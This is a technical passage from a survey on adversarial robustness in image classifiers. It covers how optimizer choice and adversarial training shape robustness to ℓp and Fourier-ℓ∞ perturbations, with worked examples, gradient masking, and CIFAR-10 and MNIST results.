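Tsilivis and colleagues tested the ranking on synthetic data with d = 512 and training sets of up to about 1,000 points. They trained linear models by coordinate descent, which has an ℓ1 bias, and by gradient descent, which has an ℓ2 bias. They also trained a diagonal linear network, w = u₊² − u₋² (with entrywise squares), which gradient descent biases toward a small ℓ1 norm.

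For every training set, they estimated the best ℓ∞ radius with a long run of coordinate descent. They then ran adversarial training at fractions of that radius, such as a quarter or a half, and computed robust accuracy exactly on 262,144 test points. The generalization gap they report is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. Nearly all runs reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, so the gap is essentially the robust test error.

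On dense inputs with dense true weights, gradient descent, coordinate descent and the diagonal network generalized about equally well without attacks. Under adversarial training with few training points, the generalization gap for gradient descent was more than 20 percentage points larger than for the other two. With only about four non-zero true weights, coordinate descent and the diagonal network were already better without attacks, and their lead was larger with attacks. Gradient descent was sometimes better when the true weights were dense and the inputs sparse, as the bounds predict.

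The 20-point difference on dense data is larger than the theory suggests, since the bounds favour ℓ2 or a tie there. This may be partly because Gaussian inputs violate the assumption behind the bounds. As calculated above, the true weights are not robust on such inputs. In the plots, the attack size is a fraction of the best radius, which tends to be larger for smaller training sets, so runs with fewer training points were also tested against stronger attacks.

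Better robustness can also come with lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs. On the dense data, after adversarial training at half the best radius, coordinate descent generalized better than gradient descent on perturbed inputs but worse on unperturbed ones.

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, derived the exact limit of the robust error for Gaussian inputs, rather than a bound. They let n and d grow in a fixed ratio and trained with a worst-case loss plus an explicit penalty on a norm of the weights. In this limit, the robust error depends on three numbers: the overlap between the learned and true weights, and the Euclidean length and dual norm of the learned weights. The overlap and length determine the error without an attack, and the dual norm determines how many correctly classified inputs an attack can cause to be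 misclassified. Vilucchio and colleagues found that penalizing the dual norm can improve both robustness and accuracy substantially, and that when data are scarce, the choice of norm matters more as ε grows.

### What adversarial training does to the profile

Let ‖w‖ₒ be the norm in which the optimizer measures its steps, and let m be the smallest signed score. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, from any starting point and for any ε below the best radius, steepest descent with very small steps on the worst-case exponential loss drives the ratio

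(m − ε‖w‖′) / ‖w‖ₒ

to its largest possible value, γ. They add that the limit minimizes a mixture of the two norms. The coefficient of the mixture follows in two steps:

1. Every classifier satisfies m ≤ γ‖w‖ₒ + ε‖w‖′, with equality for those that reach the largest ratio.
2. The best classifiers therefore minimize ‖w‖ₒ + (ε/γ)‖w‖′ among those with signed scores of at least 1.

At ε = 0, only the optimizer's norm matters. As ε approaches the best radius R, γ falls to zero and the coefficient ε/γ grows without bound, so the norm dual to the attack norm dominates. For ε between 0 and R, the classifier is maximally robust against sums of two perturbations, one of size ε in the attack norm and one of size γ in the norm dual to the optimizer's.

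The training set containing (4, 2, 1, −1) and its negative illustrates the transition. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε, gradient descent tends toward weights proportional to the input with each entry moved toward zero by ε, or set to zero if its absolute value is less than ε. The last four columns give fractions of the best radius.

| ε in training | Coefficient ε/γ | Direction of w | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Fourier-ℓ∞ |
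|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (4, 2, 1, −1) | 69% | 100% | 69% | 79% |
| 1 | 0.32 | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 88% | 94% | 58% | 76% |
| 2 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 100% | 85% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 100% | 85% | 50% | 67% |

Training against ℓ∞ perturbations raises the ℓ∞ share and lowers the other three. Here gradient descent finds the same classifier as coordinate descent once ε reaches 2, which is half the best radius of 4.

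Tsilivis and colleagues prove that when ε equals R, its largest feasible value, every classifier that withstands the attack on all training points has the largest robust margin in every norm. All optimizers therefore have the same set of solutions at this ε. They conclude that all optimizers return the same solution, which fits their experiments, where coordinate descent's advantage shrank again at large ε, but the set can contain several classifiers. On the earlier training set with (1, −1, 0, 0) and its negative, the weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) both reach the best ℓ∞ radius, 1. Gradient descent tends to the first at every ε below 1, while coordinate descent can end at the second, which has only 71% of the best ℓ2 radius. Also, the worst-case loss cannot fall to zero at exactly R, so the agreement between optimizers describes what happens as ε approaches R from below.

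### Large steps

The theorem on the mixture assumes infinitely small steps. In 2020, Li, Fang, Xu and Zhao proved the corresponding result for gradient descent with finite steps and ℓ∞ attacks, but the step size had to shrink exponentially with √d. For d = 3,072, e^(−√d) is about 10⁻²⁴. Feng and Paudice removed this restriction in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) by proving that full-batch gradient descent with any constant step size on the logistic loss converges to the classifier with the largest robust ℓ2 margin.

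Convergence is slow. After t steps, the distance between the current direction and its limit is at most a constant times (ln ln t)/ln t, and on one dataset it shrinks no faster than that. This dataset has two points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both with label +1, and the attack size is 0.25. On it, ordinary training tends to the direction (2, 1), and adversarial training to (1, 0). The value of (ln ln t)/ln t is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after 10¹².

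Large steps also cause a problem that ordinary training doesn't have. For any number of steps T above a threshold, Feng and Paudice construct a robustly separable dataset on which the worst-case loss after T steps stays above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. The dataset is a single point with one pixel of value 2 and 16T⁴ pixels of value 1/(4T²). The small pixels are below the attack size, so the limiting classifier gives them no weight. Gradient steps push their weights back and forth across zero, and with large steps the combined size of so many weights keeps the loss high. If training continues forever, the loss rises infinitely often. On any fixed dataset the loss still falls roughly like 1/t, so the predicted profile remains the correct limit, but no single bound on training time holds for all datasets.

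### Carrying the results over to Fourier norms

Tsilivis and colleagues tested only ℓ∞ perturbations, and the theorems of Vilucchio and colleagues cover ℓp norms and Euclidean norms that weight some directions more than others. Such a Euclidean norm could weight frequencies differently, but it would still limit a sum of squares rather than the largest coefficient. The implications for Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations are therefore inferred from the algebra, without experimental support.

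The bound on the attack term holds for any norm, as the table of factors shows. It has no dimension factor for Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks when training keeps the Fourier-ℓ1 norm small, as training a two-layer linear convolutional network does in the limit. For spatial ℓ∞ attacks, the same bias gives a factor of √d, which is no better than the factor for an ordinary linear classifier. In the Gaussian calculation, for example, if the true weights are one cycle of a cosine over 512 pixels, their robust accuracy on new inputs is 94% when attacks are limited to 0.05 in the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm and 31% when they are limited to 0.05 in the spatial ℓ∞ norm.

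Robust accuracy should depend on sparsity in the same way here, with frequencies in place of pixels. A small Fourier-ℓ1 norm should help most when a few frequencies determine the label. If the label depends on many frequencies but the inputs have large components at only a few, the ℓ2 bias of an ordinary linear classifier could give better robust accuracy than a small Fourier-ℓ1 norm, even against Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks. This case could arise in practice, because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies.

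Adversarial training should have opposite effects on the two-layer convolutional network depending on the attack. For Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations, the network's norm equals the dual norm of the attack, so their mixture is a multiple of that norm. Adversarial training at any feasible ε would then reach the same limit as ordinary training, but by a different path.

Adversarial training against spatial ℓ∞ perturbations should tend to a classifier that minimizes the Fourier-ℓ1 norm plus a growing multiple of the ℓ1 norm. This prediction relies on a 2022 theorem by Lyu and Zhu, which covers networks whose output scales with a fixed power of their weights and establishes only first-order conditions. In the example of a bright pixel with a faint ripple, ordinary training tends to the cosine classifier, whose robust margin is (12 − 40.71ε)/8. The classifier that uses only the bright pixel has robust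 margin (8.125 − ε)/8, which is larger once ε exceeds 0.098, about 1% of the best ℓ∞ radius. On such data, even weak adversarial training against pixel perturbations would remove the resistance to Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations that the architecture provides.

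## Non-linear networks

Practical image classifiers apply a non-linear function between their layers, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As a result, no single weight vector w describes the whole classifier. The gradient of the score can replace w near one input, but the radius formula is then approximate. Theorems about training non-linear networks concern a margin measured in the network's weights, which does not determine the distance from an input to the decision boundary. The worked examples below are original calculations.

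### The radius formula near one input

Let f(x) be the score of a network with two classes. Close to x, the score changes almost like that of a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient ∇f(x). Putting this gradient into the linear distance formula gives

r ≈ y·f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖′.

For Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations, the denominator is the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of the gradient. With several classes, f is the difference between the correct class's score and another class's score, and the relevant r is the smallest over all the other classes.

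In an appendix, Faghri and colleagues give a condition under which the formula is exact. If every classifier under consideration is linear within some distance ξ of every training point, a maximally robust classifier reaches the largest ε for which yᵢf(xᵢ) > ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖′ at every training point, provided that ε is below ξ. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the formula is exact at x if the linear piece containing x extends beyond distance r in every direction.

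Part of the linear argument fails for non-linear networks. A linear classifier's weight vector has a single dual norm, which rescaling can set to 1, so finding the most robust classifier amounts to finding the one with the largest margin. In a non-linear network, the gradient norm can differ from one training point to the next. If one point has a score of 1 and a gradient norm of 1, and another has a score of 3 and a gradient norm of 3, both have a radius of 1. Scaling the network so that no gradient norm exceeds 1 reduces the smallest score to 1/3, which understates the radius by a factor of three. Faghri and colleagues reach the maximum-margin form only by assuming that the gradient norm is constant near the data.

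In a non-linear network, the ratio between an input's robustness in one norm and in another can vary from input to input, so the order of inputs by robustness can also change with the norm. This is impossible for a linear classifier. Suppose f is linear around two inputs, with score 1 and gradient (1, 0) at the first, and score 1.2 and gradient (1, 1) at the second. The first input is more robust in ℓ∞, with a radius of 1 against 0.6, and the second is more robust in ℓ1, with a radius of 1.2 against 1.

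### Curvature and gradient masking

A function of one variable shows how the formula can overestimate the radius. Let f(x) = 1 − x − c·x², and take the input x = 0 with label +1. The score there is 1 and the slope is −1, so the formula gives a radius of 1 for every c. The true radius is the distance from 0 to the nearest root of f.

| c | Radius by the formula | True radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
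| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.1 |

The slope at 0 contains no information about how much steeper the function becomes further out. Curvature in the other direction makes the formula too pessimistic. For f(x) = 1 − x + x², the formula gives 1, although the score is positive everywhere.

A guarantee therefore needs information about the whole ball around the input. If s is the signed score, g the dual norm of the gradient, and M a bound on the second derivative of f along every direction of size 1, the radius is at least

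(√(g² + 2Ms) − g) / M.

For c = 2, M is 4 and the bound gives exactly 0.5. Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee for non-linear classifiers instead divides by the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball. Both M and this largest norm are hard to compute for a large network, but computing the gradient at one point takes a single backward pass.

When the gradient is close to zero at the data but the function falls steeply a little further away, the formula can be wrong by any factor. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can happen in ordinary networks. For example, the linear score 100·(0.1 − x) has a radius of exactly 0.1 at x = 0. Passing it through tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, changes no prediction, so the radius is still 0.1. But the slope at x = 0 shrinks to about 0.0000008, and the formula gives a radius of 1.2 million.

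Masking can also make attacks fail, since most of them follow the gradient. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) rounds to 1, and the computed slope is exactly zero. The attack has no direction to follow, so the network appears robust even though a change of 0.1 defeats it. Attacks that use the score before the final squashing function avoid this particular problem. Random starting points or perturbations made for a different network can also avoid it.

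According to Faghri and colleagues, their lemma fails in practice because of gradient masking, which strong penalties on the gradient or the curvature can cause. A penalty on the gradient norm at the training points is the natural non-linear counterpart of a penalty on ‖w‖′. For a linear classifier, lowering that norm at a fixed score is the same as widening the margin. A non-linear network can instead keep the penalty low by becoming flat at the training points and steep between them.

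### A margin measured in the weights

The theory of implicit bias has progressed furthest for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the score by a fixed power of c. A two-layer ReLU network is homogeneous with power 2, even if its hidden units have constant terms, as long as those count as weights. For a network with power L and weights θ, the parameter margin is the smallest signed score on the training set divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ, where ‖θ‖ is a norm of all the weights together.

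*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) summarizes the results for gradient descent. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li showed in 2019 that any limit of the direction of θ satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the parameter margin in the Euclidean norm. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky then proved that the direction does converge for a wide class of networks. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro showed that for ReLU networks, the limit in many cases is not even a local optimum of the margin problem.

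The parameter margin divides the score by the size of the weights, but the distance to the boundary depends on how fast the score changes with the input. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the weight vector, so the two quantities are equal if the norms are dual. They can differ when a fixed non-linear transformation φ comes before the linear layer. Training the linear layer then maximizes the distance between the boundary and the transformed inputs φ(x). If φ stretches some regions of the input space and compresses others, equal distances after the transformation correspond to unequal distances before it. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* notes that it is unclear how to compute the right notion of margin for this model without further assumptions about φ.

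In a two-layer ReLU network, the parameter margin guarantees a minimum ℓ2 radius. The ℓ2 norm of the input gradient is at most half the squared ℓ2 norm of all the weights, so the radius at every training point is at least twice the parameter margin. However, a network with a small parameter margin can still have a large radius.

### Two networks for the same hundred images

Suppose a training set has 100 inputs of 100 pixels each. Every input has a single bright pixel of height 1, and its position is different in each input. The 50 inputs with the bright pixel in the first half have label +1, and the others have label −1. Two ReLU networks with one hidden layer both give every input a signed score of exactly 1.

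The first network has the largest possible parameter margin, and it needs only one hidden unit per class. The unit for the positive class has weight 51/101 on each pixel in the first half, weight −50/101 on each pixel in the second half, and a constant of 50/101. The other unit swaps the weights of the two halves, and the score is the first unit's output minus the second's.

The second network has one hidden unit per training input. Unit i computes ReLU(2x[i] − 1), which is zero unless pixel i is brighter than one half. The score adds or subtracts this output depending on the label of training input i.

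| | Largest parameter margin | One unit per input |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of all weights | 20.1 | 447 |
| Parameter margin | 0.050 | 0.0022 |
| ℓ2 radius | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| ℓ∞ radius | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Fourier-ℓ∞ radius | 0.029 | 0.050 |
| ℓ1 radius | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The second network has a parameter margin 22 times smaller than the first but withstands five times the ℓ2 perturbation and fifty times the ℓ∞ perturbation. The attack on the first network darkens every pixel in the input's own half by 0.01 and brightens every pixel in the other half by the same amount. Each unit in that network sums 100 pixels, so these changes accumulate. In the second network, a unit does not respond to any change that leaves its pixel below one half.

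Twice the parameter margin is a lower bound on the ℓ2 radius. This bound is 0.0995 for the first network, which is almost exact, and 0.0045 for the second, which is less than a hundredth of the true radius.

On these data, the most robust linear classifiers reach radii of 0.10 in ℓ2, 0.01 in ℓ∞ and 1.0 in ℓ1. The network that maximizes the parameter margin is no more robust than these classifiers in any of the three norms. A much more robust non-linear network exists, but the preference for small weights leads to a less robust one.

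The local formula fails here as well. At each training input, the opposite class's unit is exactly at the point where ReLU switches on. Software usually sets the slope of ReLU to zero there, which gives an input gradient of length 5 and an estimated ℓ2 radius of 0.2. The attack switches the unit on immediately, so the true radius is half the estimate.

Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved in 2022 that this can happen to networks that gradient methods train. In their setting, the inputs are nearly orthogonal to each other, and every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the first-order conditions is vulnerable to small ℓ2 perturbations, although robust networks that fit the same data exist. In 2023, Spencer Frei, Vardi, Peter Bartlett and Nathan Srebro proved a similar result for data that form clusters whose centres are nearly uncorrelated. The trained networks in that setting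 classify new inputs well but are still highly vulnerable.

Gradient descent gives linear classifiers the largest possible ℓ2 radius, but these theorems show that it can leave two-layer networks much less robust in ℓ2 than they could be. The theorems depend on the geometry of the data and cover only two layers, so they don't show this for every trained network.

### Steepest descent, Muon and Adam in deep networks

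In homogeneous networks, too, the optimizer determines the norm of the weights used to define the margin. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, proved this for steepest descent with infinitely small steps in any norm. Once the network classifies all its training data correctly, a margin defined by the optimizer's norm begins to increase, and every limit point of the weights' direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing that margin.

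Gronich and Vardi extended this to optimizers with momentum. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, list the norms side by side:

| Optimizer | Norm of all the weights that training keeps small |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length |
| Muon | largest singular value in any layer |
| Adam | largest absolute weight in the network |

The results for momentum methods and Adam require the score to be a smooth function of the weights, which excludes ordinary ReLU but allows its square. The direction of the weights must converge, and the margin must stay positive in the limit. The learning rate must shrink over time, faster than 1/√t for a network of power 2 and almost as fast as 1/t for a very deep one. Like Fan and colleagues' proof for linear classifiers, the result for Adam leaves out the stability constant, and a 2021 analysis that kept it found a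 bias toward the ℓ2 margin. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also changes the result. According to Gronich and Vardi, Adam with weight decay (AdamW) leads to weights that satisfy the conditions for minimizing the loss while their largest absolute value stays below a bound.

For a two-layer fully connected linear network, these norms give the same predictions as for a single layer. For example, minimizing the largest absolute weight across both layers also minimizes the ℓ∞ norm of the combined weights, which favours robustness to ℓ1 perturbations.

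The prediction that a two-layer linear convolutional network resists Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations holds for gradient descent but need not hold for Adam. Gradient descent keeps the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of the combined weights small because a filter has the same Euclidean length in pixels and in frequencies. Muon also keeps this norm small if each filter counts as a one-row matrix, because the smallest possible length of the longer filter is the square root of the norm. Adam instead keeps the largest absolute filter weight small, and this quantity changes under the Fourier transform. With two pixels, for example, the combined weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the same Fourier-ℓ1 norm, 1.41, but the largest filter weight must be at least 1.19 to produce the first and 0.84 to produce the second, so Adam would favour the second.

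Some evidence suggests that trained networks come close to satisfying the first-order conditions. Habani and colleagues used these conditions as equations to recover training images from the final weights alone, for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This worked for gradient descent and often better for Muon. Images were harder to recover from networks trained with Adam, which the researchers attribute to Adam's conditions involving only the positions and signs of the largest weights. The experiment supports the account of training, but it did not measure robust radii.

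### Gradient spectra of convolutional networks

Ortega Caro and colleagues (2020) also tested ReLU versions of their fully connected and convolutional CIFAR-10 networks. A non-linear network has no single weight vector to transform, so they computed the gradient of the output at each test image and averaged the gradients' spectra. The full-width convolutional network had a sparser average spectrum than the fully connected one, as in the linear case.

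Their test with faint class patterns, repeated on the ReLU networks, gives stronger support because it doesn't rely on the gradient. With patterns on 10% of the Fourier coefficients, test accuracy rose from 52% to 87% for the ReLU network with full-width filters, and from 49% to 55% for the fully connected one. So the preference for few frequencies seems to persist when ReLU is added, although no theorem for these networks predicts it.

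The link from gradients to attacks is weaker. For attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the rank correlation between the spectrum of the gradient and that of the perturbation ranged from 0.28 to 0.50 across the seven ReLU networks. It was 0.33 for the full-width network with one hidden layer and 0.45 for the one with three.

As with the linear networks, under an ℓ∞ limit the perturbation should depend only on the signs of the gradient's entries. If those entries are normally distributed, the vector of signs equals a multiple of the gradient plus a remainder that contains 36% of the vector's squared length. The remainder spreads over more frequencies than the gradient does, so it can dominate where the gradient's spectrum is weak, and a rank correlation gives those frequencies as much weight as the strong ones. The correlation can therefore be modest even if the attacks follow the linear prediction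 exactly. Comparing the perturbation with the sign of the gradient would have tested the prediction directly.

For the ReLU networks, the paper also reports the norms of the perturbations' spectra. The ratio of the Fourier-ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm measures how spread out a spectrum is and does not depend on the scaling of the transform.

| ReLU network | Fourier-ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
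| Fully connected | 534 | 22.1 | 24.2 |
| Full-width convolution | 405 | 20.6 | 19.7 |
| Narrow filters | 665 | 24.6 | 27.0 |
| ResNet18 | 627 | 22.4 | 27.9 |

The perturbations against the full-width network were the most concentrated. Ortega Caro and colleagues also describe those against the narrow-filter network as having smaller Fourier-ℓ1 norms, but their figures show the opposite, as they did for the linear networks. ResNet18, a standard deep network with narrow filters, resembles the narrow-filter network here rather than the full-width one, so the theorem's architecture doesn't represent the networks people use well.

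These results do not measure robustness. The attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of test images for every network, including vision transformers, which use almost no convolutions and whose perturbations had more energy at low frequencies. A concentrated perturbation shows which frequencies the attacker used under a pixel limit, but not how large a Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation the network would have withstood.

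### Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 models

In 2021, Faghri and colleagues ran Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks on models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Of the 26 entries in their list, ten are models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, nine against ℓ2 attacks, and six against common image corruptions such as noise and blur, while one is an ordinary model. Two names appear twice in the list.

For a non-linear model, one step along the normalized spectrum of the gradient no longer gives the worst perturbation, so the attack took 20 steps and computed a new gradient each time. To keep the total perturbation within the limit, the attack only has to shrink each Fourier coefficient whose magnitude exceeds ε. For every model, the researchers recorded the largest ε at which accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point.

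This number differs from a classifier's robust radius because it is measured on test images and one image in a hundred is allowed to fail. It is also an upper estimate, since a stronger attack might succeed at a smaller ε.

Models trained only against corruptions did about as well as models trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks. At ε = 20/255, which the researchers still consider perceptually small, every model had almost zero accuracy. They conclude that Fourier-ℓ∞ is a strong attack against current defences.

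Under the paper's 1/√d scaling, Parseval's identity implies that spatial and Fourier limits with the same ε allow perturbations of the same maximum length. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this length is ε√3072.

| ε | Maximum length under either limit |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.74 |
| 20/255 | 4.35 |

Defences against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 commonly train with perturbations of ℓ2 norm 0.5, and defences against ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255. A Fourier-ℓ∞ limit of 20/255 allows an ℓ2 norm nearly nine times the first limit and two and a half times the largest ℓ2 norm possible under the second. The attacker can also concentrate the change, since turning a single pixel from black to white gives a Fourier-ℓ∞ norm of only 8/255. We would expect near-zero accuracy under such a large limit, so it doesn't show that the models are especially weak in the Fourier domain.

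The same arithmetic affects the comparison between frequency bands. Against an ordinary model, Faghri and colleagues needed ε = 50/255 for an attack restricted to low frequencies but only 8/255 for an unrestricted one. They conclude more generally that high-frequency attacks succeed with smaller perturbations than low-frequency ones. An attack restricted to N frequencies per colour channel has a length of at most ε√(3N), so a low band of about 26 of the 1,024 frequencies has the same maximum length at 50/255 as the full spectrum at 8/255. The difference in ε may therefore come partly from the width of the band rather than the model's sensitivity.

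These tests could not have confirmed or refuted the theorem about linear convolutional networks, because the models are non-linear, have ten classes and, in most cases, were trained for robustness. The tests also didn't include a network without convolutions for comparison. The experiment shows that the attack works on deep networks and that the existing defences don't protect against it.

In linear models, robustness approaches its maximum as the coefficient of the penalty shrinks. Colin Wei and colleagues had extended the underlying margin result to fully connected ReLU networks, but with a margin in the weights. In a separate experiment, Faghri and colleagues tested whether the linear pattern holds for a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Robustness got worse as the coefficient shrank.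 Faghri and colleagues suggest that a larger network, the right perturbation size and longer training might restore the linear pattern, but they did not test this.

### Optimizers under adversarial training

*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) compares gradient descent with sign gradient descent on ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no bias terms, trained on random subsets of MNIST to distinguish the digits 2 and 7. Without attacks, the two optimizers reached about the same test accuracy. With adversarial training at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, both reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but sign gradient descent had a robust test accuracy 4.1 percentage points higher, averaged over three random seeds.

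The linear theory does not explain this advantage, because it pairs sign gradient descent with robustness to ℓ1 perturbations and coordinate descent with robustness to ℓ∞ ones. The researchers chose sign gradient descent because it was easier to train than the other alternatives to gradient descent.

They also trained convolutional networks with constants on all ten digits, and gradient descent did better, especially with fewer training images and stronger attacks. Changing the architecture therefore reversed the ranking of the two optimizers, much as replacing a fully connected linear network with a convolutional one changes the norm that gradient descent favours. But nobody knows which margin either optimizer favours in these non-linear convolutional networks, so the reversal was observed rather than predicted.

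In a larger comparison from May 2026, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), AdamW and Muon. The table gives test accuracy for PreActResNet-18, a deep convolutional network, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. The results for each run come from its checkpoint with the best ℓ∞ robustness.

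| Attack in training | Optimizer | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | SGD | 78.6% | 45.8% | 58.2% | 8.1% |
| ℓ∞ | AdamW | 65.2% | 39.6% | 47.8% | 10.1% |
| ℓ∞ | Muon | 78.0% | 43.9% | 58.6% | 10.2% |
| ℓ1 | SGD | 84.1% | 17.1% | 59.2% | 53.1% |
| ℓ1 | AdamW | 71.5% | 21.8% | 54.6% | 49.6% |

The attack used in training affected the profile much more than the optimizer did. Switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 attacks raised SGD's ℓ1 accuracy by 45 points, while switching optimizers under ℓ∞ attacks changed ℓ1 accuracy by about 2 points. For linear classifiers, adversarial training likewise shifts the solution toward the norm dual to the attack's.

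The remaining differences don't follow the linear predictions. Adam should favour robustness to ℓ1 perturbations, but under ℓ1 training AdamW was 3.4 points behind SGD against ℓ1 perturbations and 4.7 points ahead against ℓ∞ ones. AdamW's accuracy without an attack was also about 13 points lower, so these comparisons reflect its effect on overall accuracy as well as on robustness. AdamW also uses weight decay, which the theorem for Adam doesn't include.

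Muon differed from SGD more clearly in how robustness changed late in training. Under ℓ∞ training, SGD's ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 45.8% at the best checkpoint to 41.7% at the end, while Muon's fell only from 43.9% to 43.7%, so Muon finished ahead. Gradient descent had also lost robustness late in training on MNIST, while sign gradient descent had not. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, SGD was more robust than Muon.

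Yan and colleagues attribute Muon's behaviour to a limit on the largest singular value of each layer's weights. Each step changes a layer by a matrix whose singular values are all close to 1, and weight decay pulls the weights back toward zero, so a layer's largest singular value cannot settle above about 1 divided by the decay rate. They use these limits to guarantee that a prediction is safe if the gap between the two highest scores exceeds a constant times the product of the limits over all layers.

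With their decay rate of 0.0005, the ceiling is about 2,000 per layer. Even a two-layer network would need a score gap of nearly 10 million for the ceiling to guarantee safety from ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. The researchers call the ceiling a structural property, not a tight certificate. It is the same for any data and directly limits only ℓ2 sensitivity, so it cannot determine which perturbation norm a Muon-trained network resists best. The researchers tested attacks in the three spatial norms but none with a Fourier limit.
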